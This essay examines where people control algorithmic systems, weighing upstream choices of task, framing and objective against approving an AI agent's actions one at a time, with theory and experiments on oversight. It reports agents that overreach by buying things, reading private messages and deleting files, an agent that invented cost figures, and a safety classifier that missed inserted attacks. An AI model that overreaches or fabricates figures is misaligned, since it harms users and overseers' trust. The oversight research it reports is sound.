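# Where people control algorithmic systems: choosing tasks, framing problems and setting objectives, or supervising each decision

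## The points at which people can influence an algorithmic system

An algorithmic system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions, together with the people and rules around it, such as a credit-scoring program and the loan officers who use it. People can influence such a system before it acts, by choosing its tasks, defining its problem and setting its goal, or while it acts, by checking its decisions one at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight, including the ability to override or reverse an output, as a main safeguard, and that chatbot providers advise users to check the answers. It is disputed whether most of people's influence comes from this checking.

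### One task from start to finish

Suppose a firm rents its computers and storage from a cloud provider, and the bill has grown faster than its sales. The finance director hands the problem to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Firms can already buy such agents. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a preview of its FinOps Agent ("FinOps" means managing cloud spending), which answers questions about costs, points out idle or oversized machines and opens tickets for engineers (AWS, 2026).

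Before anyone writes an instruction, the director has already chosen to address cloud spending rather than the travel budget, and to use an agent rather than an engineer with a spreadsheet. She also has to decide how much the agent may do. In *Agentic FinOps*, Oliver (2026) ranks the options from fixed scripts, through agents that investigate a jump in spending but change nothing, to agents that resize a live database within preset limits. He recommends giving the agent a specific job with a measurable outcome rather than a broad mandate to "optimize cloud". Choices like these are *selection*, which means deciding which tasks, cases, systems or options anyone will consider.

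Setting permissions is also a form of selection. Administrators of the AWS agent set its access and policies, and ordinary users ask questions and start investigations within those limits. An administrator can restrict the agent to certain accounts or regions or, as AWS describes, cap the financial impact of automated actions. If the agent can reach only the firm's test machines, it will not produce proposals about the machines that serve customers. Oliver wants such limits set in a policy outside the model, because an agent should not define its own authority and limits written in the prompt (the instructions that the model reads) are weak.

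Someone then has to define "cost." AWS's *Choosing advanced options*, a help page for its cost-reporting tool, lists five measures. In its worked example, a customer reserves a small machine for a year and pays $30 upfront and $2.48 a month. By default, the tool shows these fees as a spike on the day AWS charges them. In the "amortized" view, the same machine costs about $0.165 a day. The FinOps Foundation (2026), an industry body, publishes a billing standard that requires four measures. As Microsoft explains, list cost uses the public price and contracted cost uses the price the customer has negotiated. The other two differ mainly in timing. Billed cost is what the invoice shows for the period, while effective cost spreads a prepaid commitment over the use it covers.

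The difference can reverse the agent's advice. Suppose the firm could get a discount by prepaying for a year of machines that run day and night. The purchase would raise this month's billed cost but lower the effective cost of the whole year. An agent told to cut this month's billed cost should avoid the deal, while one told to cut effective cost should recommend it. The analyst who chose the column may not have thought of that choice as a spending decision. Choosing the column is part of *framing*, which means turning a practical aim into a defined problem with its categories, data and instructions.

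The *objective* is the quantity or goal that people build or tell the system to pursue. One example is "Cut effective cost by 15 per cent this quarter without slowing the website". Without the last four words, it would be a different objective, which the agent could meet by shrinking machines until pages load very slowly. Framing and objective-setting overlap here, since naming the cost measure is partly framing and partly objective-setting. Roughly, framing determines what counts as a cost, and the objective determines how far to reduce it and what to protect in the process. Selection, framing and objective-setting are together called the *upstream choices*, because people make them before the system acts.

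When the agent starts work, it finds a disk with no machine attached to it and issues a *permission prompt*, a request that a person approve one action before it runs. An engineer allows the deletion or refuses it. This is *act-by-act supervision*, in which a person reviews, approves or overrides individual decisions or actions as they arise. A refusal is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the system's output in a particular case. In a session for a FinOps Foundation conference, S&P Global described agents that resize its cloud machines with human approval built into the workflow. *FinOps Agent* (2025), a research paper, likewise describes an agent that carries out optimisations people have approved. In a case that Oliver reports, a financial services firm's agent only checks a machine's processor and network history and files a ticket, and the engineers make the change themselves.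 A firm may also use *plan review*, in which a person approves or rejects the agent's whole proposed course of work before it starts. Plan review is hard to classify as early or late control because the reviewer acts before the system does but already has concrete proposals to read.

In *later review*, somebody judges the result at the end of the quarter. The result can be hard to interpret. A bill that fell by 12 per cent may have fallen because customers left, and a saving on one measure of cost may vanish on another. Review also comes too late to reverse most individual actions, though AWS's tools can save a copy of an idle disk before deleting it, so that the firm can restore it. The review mostly informs the upstream choices for the next quarter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts single outputs,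 from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain it.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on AI governance usually classify human roles by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the common three-way division, which the table applies to the cloud bill.

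| Position | What the person does | In the cloud-cost example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | An engineer allows or refuses each deletion |
| On the loop | Monitors and intervenes on exceptions | An engineer watches the agent's actions as they happen and halts it when one looks wrong |
| Over the loop | Sets objectives and reviews overall results | The finance director sets the savings target and reads the quarterly figures |

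The third category in the trustworthy AI guidelines hosted by the European Commission is "human-in-command", which is roughly the same as "over the loop".

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, without whose contribution the process yields no decision, from a person on the loop, who can stop or redirect a process that runs by default. According to *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), the person on the loop intervenes on her own judgment, not at the system's request. Changing one default moves a person between the two roles. For example, if an engineer is out ill, a system that needs her approval to delete a disk will delete nothing, while a system that deletes the disk in an hour unless she objects will carry out every deletion.

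"Over the loop" lumps together two kinds of oversight that Baum and Laux separate. *Anticipatory* oversight means setting limits before the system operates, and *asynchronous* oversight means reviewing what it did. Only anticipatory oversight is an upstream choice. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as oversight only if someone can revisit them while the system is in service; otherwise, they are ordinary design.

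One person can hold several of these positions. An agent that asks its user for approval makes that user an overseer as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is about this double role. The engineer who started the clean-up and then approves its steps is judging work that she asked for. Darapaneni and colleagues call approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. That seems too strong as a general statement, since current agents do issue permission prompts, but it is plausible for a job with thousands of small steps. They suggest requiring approval for certain classes of action, so that, say, deletions need approval and reports do not.

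### Influence, authority and latitude

*Influence* means how far outcomes would differ if a person had made a different choice at a given point, provided they might really have made it. A person's position does not determine how much influence they have. An engineer who may refuse any deletion but in practice would approve every one has no influence over the firm's disks, because automatic approval would leave exactly the same disks. The analyst who chose the cost column may have had no formal say over spending, but he could easily have chosen the other column, and the firm would then have bought different things.

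Formal authority, the right on paper to decide, is a poor guide to who can influence a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the causal power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly. Authority helps with the first condition but does little for the rest. For example, an engineer asked to approve a disk deletion can stop it, but she cannot tell whether she should if the prompt shows only the disk's serial number.

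Feeling in control is different from having influence. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. People can also have influence without feeling it, as with the analyst, who felt that he was filling in a form. A survey that asks people whether they feel in charge therefore does not measure their influence.

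Rare cases make influence harder to measure. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches closely and never steps in makes no causal difference to the outputs she lets pass, although she would have stopped a bad one. If an engineer refuses one disk deletion in a thousand, her influence looks trivial by count. But if that disk held the only copy of the customer records, the loss she prevented may exceed everything the agent saved. Who has more influence therefore depends on whether we count outcomes or weigh them by importance.

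*Latitude* is the range of outcomes that a person can still bring about at a given step. In the example, it mostly shrinks from step to step. The director could have left the cloud bill alone or spent the year renegotiating the contract. Once the administrator confines the agent to test machines, no later approval can lower the cost of serving customers. At the permission prompt, the engineer can only approve or refuse the disk's deletion. Latitude can widen again when a saved copy makes a deletion reversible, or when an engineer's refusal leads someone to rewrite the instructions. Knowledge of the specific case tends to increase as latitude shrinks, so the engineer has on her screen a disk that the director has never heard of.

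### The claim and the case against it

The claim examined here has a weak form, that early choices usually shape more outcomes than later checks do, and a strong form, that later checks add almost nothing once people have made the early choices. A manager who accepts the weak form might keep every permission prompt and assign her best people to the objective first, whereas the strong form would be a reason to remove the prompts. Solid evidence that checkers regularly improve outcomes would refute the strong form but not the weak one. A proper test of the weak form would vary both the objective and the checking in the same setting and compare the effects.

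The first argument for both forms is that an objective affects every case, while a check affects only one. The cost measure influences what the agent proposes and what it leaves out, and a reviewer cannot choose an option she does not see. Baum and Laux also expect that the speed, opacity and scale of agents' actions may make reactive oversight ineffective, while limits set in advance remain workable.

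The opposing view is that only someone who sees the case can catch what the designers did not foresee. For example, a rule to remove any machine idle for ninety days would remove one that has sat idle for eleven months but prepares the annual tax filing. An engineer who remembers last April would keep it. The firm could have written an exception, but people often think of exceptions only when a case comes up. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gathers related reasons from earlier research: a person who follows an agent's work can bring in context and expertise, and can adapt when requirements shift or something unexpected happens. Agents may also fail to follow advance instructions. Oliver describes a home-made cost agent that fabricated cost numbers even though its builder had explicitly told it never to invent figures. On this view, a bad objective makes checking more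 valuable, since the same error will repeat until somebody checks a case and notices. Checkers would then have some of the influence that seems to belong to good rules, because their refusals showed the firm what to write.

Researchers study where people influence algorithmic systems in several ways, each suited to different questions. They can use theory to work out the conditions under which early choices limit later ones, but not how often those conditions hold. In controlled experiments, they know the right answer and can vary what the checker sees, which isolates the effect of checking, though usually on short tasks with little at stake. When a company changes the objective of a system already in use, researchers can compare results before and after to measure the effect of an upstream choice at full scale, but they can seldom compare it with the effect of a change in checking. Records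 of overrides show how often officials and professionals depart from a score, and sometimes whether they were right to, but omit cases where the score swayed a judgment without anyone noting it. Field studies of drivers, couriers and other platform workers examine *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, direct, rate, reward and dismiss workers. Like studies inside firms and public agencies, they can identify the steps at which people still have room to choose, but they cover too few sites to show how large the effect is elsewhere. Usage records of AI agents cover far more decisions than any observer could follow, but they don't show whether a person read a request before approving it.

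## Theory: why early choices can limit later ones, and why they may not

Most of the theory relevant to this question predates modern AI. It comes from the study of offices, legislatures and firms, where someone had to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to the person doing the work.

### The premises of a decision

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Herbert Simon (1997) compares a major with a machine gunner. The gunner does the fighting, but the major probably influences the battle more than any single gunner because he chooses the gunner's position and objective. Simon describes a person as physically able to do many things at any moment, with some process narrowing them down to the one he does. An organisation does part of this narrowing by setting the scope of his duties, deciding who may make further decisions for him, and imposing any other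 limits needed to coordinate him with his colleagues. For example, when a group builds a ship, the design it has adopted limits everyone who works on the hull.

Much of this control works through *premises*, the facts and values from which a person reasons. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a passage saying that people can reason only after they have received values to pursue and facts about the world. Simon's definition of an organisation, as quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a critical blog post, includes the pattern of communication that gives members much of their information and many of their assumptions and goals. An organisation that supplies the premises can therefore leave its members free to reason and still predict roughly what they will conclude. In the cloud-bill example, the analyst who picked the cost column supplied a premise. An engineer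 who reads on a permission prompt that a change will cut effective cost by 9 per cent may reason correctly from that figure and never ask how the change would affect billed cost.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalls studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–5, when the school board and the public works department ran them together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's objective, and neither seemed to be trying to gain power. Yet they argued continually over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Nobody had measured what an extra dollar would achieve in either use,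 so no calculation could settle the argument. Simon and Dearborn later tested the idea by asking businessmen to read a case about a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. The Milwaukee case shows that fixing the objective can leave the main dispute unresolved, but one city and one casebook exercise cannot show how often framing matters more than the objective.

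Simon argued that people who cannot compare every option search until they find one that meets their aspirations and then stop, which he called *satisficing*. If an approver picks the first acceptable option on a list, whoever ordered the list earlier can influence her choice without removing any options.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built on Simon in *Complex Organizations* (1972), where he distinguished control by direct orders, by rules and by premises. Orders need a superior who watches, and rules need someone to write them and check compliance. Control through premises needs the least watching, because the subordinate narrows the alternatives himself, and for the same reason he has little to object to. (Michael Burawoy later described factory workers who came to accept the rules of production by making small choices within them.)

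Simon insisted that people at every level of an organisation keep making decisions after someone has set its general purpose, so his argument does not support the strong form of the claim, that later decisions add almost nothing. In one of his examples, a recreation administrator never consciously weighs his department's aims against each other. If the programme emphasises athletics for adolescent boys, that aim has a large weight in practice, whatever the administrator had in mind. By the same reasoning, engineers who approve every deletion on the test machines without question, but question every deletion on the customer-facing ones, help to set the firm's objective each time they respond to a prompt.

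The blog post argues that Simon expected too much coherence from organisations. It says he described high-level goals breaking down neatly into lower-level tasks, and paid too little attention to mixed motives, conflicts between units and information that never leaves a department. If so, premises sent from the top often change or get lost on the way down, and early control is weaker in practice than in his theory.

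### Keeping a matter off the agenda

*Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, responded to political scientists who measured power by who won open disputes. It argued that people also exercise power when they keep a dispute from coming into the open. Its example is a professor who decides to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, so the minutes would record no conflict. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to be alone in his view, or think the university's procedures would block his proposal.

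Critics replied that nobody can study events that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz answered that researchers should begin with the institution's existing values and procedures, then ask whom these favour and which complaints are never heard. This is harder than counting votes and depends more on the researcher's own view of what people would have complained about. But it identifies a gap in the records that algorithmic systems leave. A log of permission prompts covers only the actions that an agent proposed. If the agent is confined to test machines, the log may show an engineer approving or rejecting every action but contain nothing about the machines that account for most of the bill.

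### What a veto is worth

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) built a model of agenda control with a definite outcome. One party makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it, as when officials put a public budget to a referendum. If the second party rejects the proposal, a fallback takes effect, usually the status quo or an amount set by law.

On a numbered scale of possible outcomes, the approver's ideal is 4 and the proposer's is 10. The approver dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from 4. If refusal leaves 0, four points from her ideal, she will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far away. The proposer therefore offers 8. If refusal leaves 3, only one point from her ideal, she will accept nothing above 5, so he offers 5. In general, when refusal leaves an outcome q that is below her ideal a, the highest offer she accepts is 2a − q.

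| Refusal leaves | Highest offer she accepts | Result | Change from having no veto (result 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

She has the same formal right to refuse in every row, but the value of that veto depends on the situation she would face after using it. In the first row, refusing would leave her worse off than nothing, perhaps because it would wreck work already under way, so the veto changes nothing. Whoever sets the fallback has therefore shaped the outcome before the proposal arrives. A firm that wants its engineers' refusals to count might do more by making refusal less disruptive, for instance by letting the agent carry on with the rest of the job, than by adding another approval step.

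The model assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from a proposer who knows what the approver will tolerate. The approver's position improves when this assumption is relaxed. Suppose the numbers stand for machines to remove, and an agent with a target for savings proposes removing eight in one package. An engineer who thinks four should go may approve the package if the alternative is keeping them all. Case-by-case supervision gives her an advantage over a single yes or no to the whole plan, because the agent has to ask about each machine separately and she can approve her four and refuse the others.

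### Formal and real authority

The agenda model assumes that the approver knows what she is approving. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drop that assumption in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has formal authority over a subordinate who proposes projects. The projects look alike to anyone uninformed, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each party can put effort into learning which project is which. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

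If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has *real authority*, meaning effective control over the choice, with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate are informed. Although the superior has the formal right to decide every case, with E = 0.1 and e = 0.9 she makes the choice in only 10 per cent of them. The subordinate makes it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, and no project is chosen in the remaining 9 per cent.

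Her approvals are sensible given what she knows, so telling her to take her duties more seriously would not address the cause. She needs either more information or a subordinate whose interests are closer to hers. But investigating more takes her time, and it also reduces the subordinate's effort, because he benefits from that effort mainly when she does not overrule him.

For a simple form of his effort costs, suppose that his probability of being informed is e = 1 − E, which fits the figures above. If the superior raises E from 0.1 to 0.5, e falls from 0.9 to 0.5. She then decides in half of all cases, he decides in a quarter, and nothing happens in the remaining quarter. Let α be the share of her best possible benefit that she gets when he chooses. Her expected benefit, as a share of that best possible benefit, changes from 0.1 + 0.81α to 0.5 + 0.25α. Closer supervision leaves her worse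 off if α exceeds about 0.71, even before counting her own effort. Supervising less can therefore be better for her when the two want nearly the same thing.

The argument about information applies well to software, and the experiments on people who check machine output measure something close to E. But the argument about effort applies poorly, because software has no career to protect and no obvious reason to investigate less when somebody may overrule it. Aghion and Tirole's model also assumes that an informed subordinate knows which project is which, and this is too generous an assumption for AI agents. An agent can recommend an action just as fluently when it has the facts wrong, so a superior who approves on trust bears a risk that the model leaves out.

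### A measure of shrinking latitude

Information theory can describe how the room for choice shrinks from step to step. The following illustration does not measure any real organisation.

Suppose a project could end in any of 16 equally likely outcomes. It takes four evenly balanced yes-or-no answers to single one out, so the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 *bits*. Call the outcome X, and suppose that selection (S), framing (F), the objective (O) and the approvals (A) together determine it. The chain rule for information then divides the total among them:

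H(X) = I(X;S) + I(X;F|S) + I(X;O|S,F) + I(X;A|S,F,O)

H(X) is the uncertainty at the start. Each term on the right is the number of bits one choice removes, given the choices before it. The table applies the rule to two imaginary firms. In the first, every stage halves the options. In the second, selection halves them, the framing and objective are too loose to exclude anything, and an engineer then makes a yes-or-no decision about each of three disks.

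| Stage | First firm: outcomes left | Bits removed | Second firm: outcomes left | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Framing | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Objective | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Approvals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Upstream choices account for three of the four bits in the first firm and one of the four in the second. The same rule describes both firms, so it doesn't establish which stage usually accounts for the most bits. Even the shrinking of uncertainty about the result is a matter of arithmetic, because learning one more choice never increases it on average. Showing that early choices dominate requires measuring how the bits are divided between stages in actual organisations.

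Measuring influence in bits also leaves out how much is at stake. If nobody can predict which one deletion in a thousand the engineer will refuse, her decisions carry about 0.011 bits each, while those of a colleague who approves or refuses by tossing a coin carry a full bit each. But if each ordinary deletion saves $20 and the disk she kept held records worth $1 million, her one refusal protected about fifty times as much as the other 999 deletions saved together ($19,980). Measured in bits, she still has far less influence than her colleague. To weigh outcomes by importance instead, somebody has to judge what each one is worth.

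### Designers and procedures

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis applied a similar idea to government offices in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Michael Lipsky had already shown how police officers, social workers and other front-line officials, whom he called "street-level bureaucrats", make policy in practice when they adapt general rules to particular people. Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed this discretion in Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials judged cases themselves. Later they worked at screens that led them through each case, and eventually the software issued most decisions without them.

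The discretion moved to the people who turned the law into software. For example, a law might give a larger grant to students who live away from home. A caseworker could ask about a student who sleeps at her parents' house four nights a week. A programmer has to write a test for "away from home" that will settle her case and every similar one, probably before anyone has thought of her. Bovens and Zouridis saw this as a constitutional problem because system designers were making substantive legal choices outside the controls meant for legislators and officials. They confined the argument to agencies that make large numbers of standard decisions, so it applies much less to a teacher or a police officer on patrol.

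Legislators can also use early control deliberately. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast asked how a legislature can control an agency that knows more than it does. The legislature can monitor the agency, either through regular inspections ("police patrols") or by waiting for affected citizens to complain ("fire alarms"). Inspections take expert time, and punishment comes only after the event. A less demanding alternative is to fix the agency's procedures in advance by specifying what information it must gather, whom it must hear and what reasons it must give. Colin McCubbins summarises the argument in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*. He writes that legislators can stack the deck in favour of chosen interests and then leave the agency on "autopilot",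 because the procedures keep it responsive to those interests as they change.

McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google and the son of one of the three, applies the argument to algorithms. He argues that threats of punishment do not work on software, and that much of it cannot give the kind of reasons that hearings and courts demand of officials. He therefore wants policymakers to limit how far an algorithm can stray before they run it, by standardising the rules around it for data, computation and deployment. This resembles Oliver's advice to keep an agent's spending limits outside the model. McCubbins does not test his proposal by comparing agencies that followed it with agencies that did not. He also overstates his case when he calls computation objective by nature and human adjudication subjective. The arithmetic may be objective, but people choose the data and the target, as the designers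 in the Dutch agencies did, and procedures that run on autopilot preserve those people's errors as well as their intentions.

### Why people leave decisions until late

The arguments so far mostly favour deciding early, but Simon also gives one of the best arguments for waiting. In his Nobel lecture, he asks why so many people work as employees, under an employer's authority, when they could sell specified services by contract. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which letters they are. The employment contract lets the employer postpone the choice until the uncertainty has gone, with little disadvantage to either. Simon compares this with keeping wealth in a form that is easy to spend.

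Economists later generalised the point in the theory of *incomplete contracts*, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart developed with John Moore. No contract can list everything that might happen, so someone must hold the *residual control rights*, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, these rights belong to the owner of the assets. The more often events fall outside the contract, the more the outcome depends on who holds these rights and the less on who drafted the terms. Instructions to an AI agent are an incomplete contract in this sense. Under the ninety-day rule for idle machines, for example, somebody must still decide what to do with the machine that prepares the tax filing.

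A small calculation shows when it is better to wait. Suppose two actions are equally likely to be right, and the right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Deciding now is worth 50 on average. Leaving the choice to a reviewer who will pick correctly with probability p, at a cost of 10 for her time and the delay, is worth 100p − 10. If p is 0.8, waiting is worth 70 and is clearly better. If p is 0.55, waiting is worth 45, and the firm should decide at the start. The case for late decisions therefore depends on what the reviewer knows, which is the same quantity that matters in Aghion and Tirole's model.

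The French sociologist Michel Crozier concluded that discretion survives strict rules and gathers around whatever uncertainty remains, in the hands of those with the skill to deal with it. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on his book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), which includes a study of a state-owned industrial monopoly. Rules governed almost everything in its factories, but nobody could write a rule for when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they decided how and when repairs took place, which gave them more power than their place in the hierarchy would suggest. Managers who respond to each failure with stricter rules can create a vicious circle in which the organisation grows steadily less able to correct itself.

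Pääkkönen and colleagues apply this to algorithms using three cases from earlier research. American judges who received risk scores ignored, manipulated or openly criticised them, and could do so partly because courts had no tradition of treating such scores as evidence. In Los Angeles, software used questionnaire answers to rank homeless people for housing, and discretion moved to the workers who recorded those answers. Agencies interpreted the same questions differently, and workers sometimes judged applicants by their attitude. On crowdwork platforms, where software accepts or rejects people's work on small online tasks, workers could not overrule a rejection, so they shared advice privately about what would be accepted.

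The housing case complicates the division between early and late control. The data workers acted case by case, but before the algorithm ran, and they supplied its factual premises in Simon's sense. They neither designed the ranking nor overrode it. Bovens and Zouridis's account of discretion moving to designers is incomplete for such a system, because some discretion moved to the workers who entered the data. Their discretion did not always serve the applicants, as some workers used it to impose their own ideas of how homeless people should live.

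Pääkkönen and colleagues chose their cases to show people making use of uncertainty in automated systems, so the cases show that discretion can survive extensive automation, but not how much of it usually does. They suggest that designers deliberately preserve some uncertainty. For instance, a court system might require a judge to record her own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and require justifications for both predictions when they differ widely. They present this as an idea for research, not a tested remedy.

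Crozier's maintenance workers had two advantages: the rules did not cover their work, and they knew how to repair the machines. On this theory, an engineer gains real influence only where the rules leave a question open and she can find out the answer. She has nothing to decide when she is asked to permit a routine deletion that existing policy already settles. If a permission prompt shows her only a serial number, she may have a real decision to make but no way to learn what she needs to make it.

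## Experiments on people who check decisions one at a time

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's veto is worth little unless she can tell the projects apart. Experimenters can measure a similar ability in people who check machines by planting an error and counting how many people catch it.

### Automation bias and the control problem

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists began to study its causes long before modern AI. After wartime radar operators missed signals on long watches, Norman Mackworth (1948) reproduced the problem with a clock-like dial whose pointer occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Participants missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant leaves its operators to do this kind of monitoring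 and takes away the practice they need to step in competently.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested how a machine's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who only had to watch the gauges did well, which suggests that the others could recognise a failure but were attending to something else.

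Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) distinguished two kinds of mistake that people make with an automated aid. People make omission errors when they miss events that the aid fails to flag, and commission errors when they follow its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradict it. An engineer who approves a bad deletion makes a commission error. If she never looks for idle machines that the agent has overlooked, she makes an omission error, which won't appear in any record of permission prompts.

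John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) used the term *control problem* for people's tendency to grow complacent and pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. If a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its checker catches 60 per cent of the errors, she prevents six errors per hundred cases and lets four through. If the system improves until it is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, but her catch rate falls to 10 per cent, she prevents 0.1 errors per hundred cases and lets 0.9 through. Fewer errors get through than before, but her checking now prevents almost none.

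The AI Act addresses this by requiring overseers to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted by Darapaneni and colleagues). Awareness is probably not enough. Darapaneni and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) describes an online experiment in which participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports, possibly from the same experiment, that people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The piece also gives cases in which people did catch errors, including drivers who took over from a self-driving car in danger and chatbot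 users who spotted false statements. The drivers could see the danger for themselves, and the chatbot users presumably knew something about the subject.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the largest recent test of people who approve an AI agent's actions. The agent was Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement Anthropic published in August, compares human approval with "auto mode", in which a model called a *classifier* reviews each action instead and blocks any it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

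Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

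The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
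| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both the testers and the classifier, and let either one stop a command, would have stopped 943 commands. Its catch rate would have been 89.6 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for the testers alone, but only about half a percentage point higher than the classifier's rate alone. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where a second reviewer would have helped most. The two therefore tended to overlook the same commands.

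Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands that appeared later in a session, about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17 per cent early on. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The control problem predicts this pattern, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it did not, the late figures may include more people who click quickly and so get through many prompts.

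There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to engineers at work. Anthropic ran the study and published it to justify a change to its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk and did not know the codebase as its owners would. Each was given only one planted command, so the study is weak evidence of whether particular people are reliably good at catching such commands. The announcement also gives no count of harmless commands that either reviewer blocked, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use, which is consistent with many of them approving out of habit.

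The classifier checks actions one at a time, as the testers did. With auto mode, though, people choose the criteria beforehand, and a model applies them to every action. The study therefore supports settling the criteria early, but it also shows that checking individual actions can work when the checker doesn't tire. Anthropic did not vary the agent's objective, so the result cannot show whether a better objective would have prevented more harm than either kind of check.

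The classifier's errors depend partly on the information it is given. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out what the classifier would miss. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Rules written in advance, and the people who wrote "ask"

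People who tire of approving an AI agent's actions could instead write rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people who do not work in software and found that it protected them less than approving every action. This is the most direct experimental evidence against the idea that earlier control is better.

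The 113 participants in the analysis each supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the user's requests, which Yan calls *overreach*. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet. All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions.

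Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand and let eight run. It passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group set one standing rule for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The options for each rule were "allow", "ask" and "never". Five of the 18 actions, none of which overreached, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

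| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the participant was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups, so the groups that blocked more did not do so by refusing everything.

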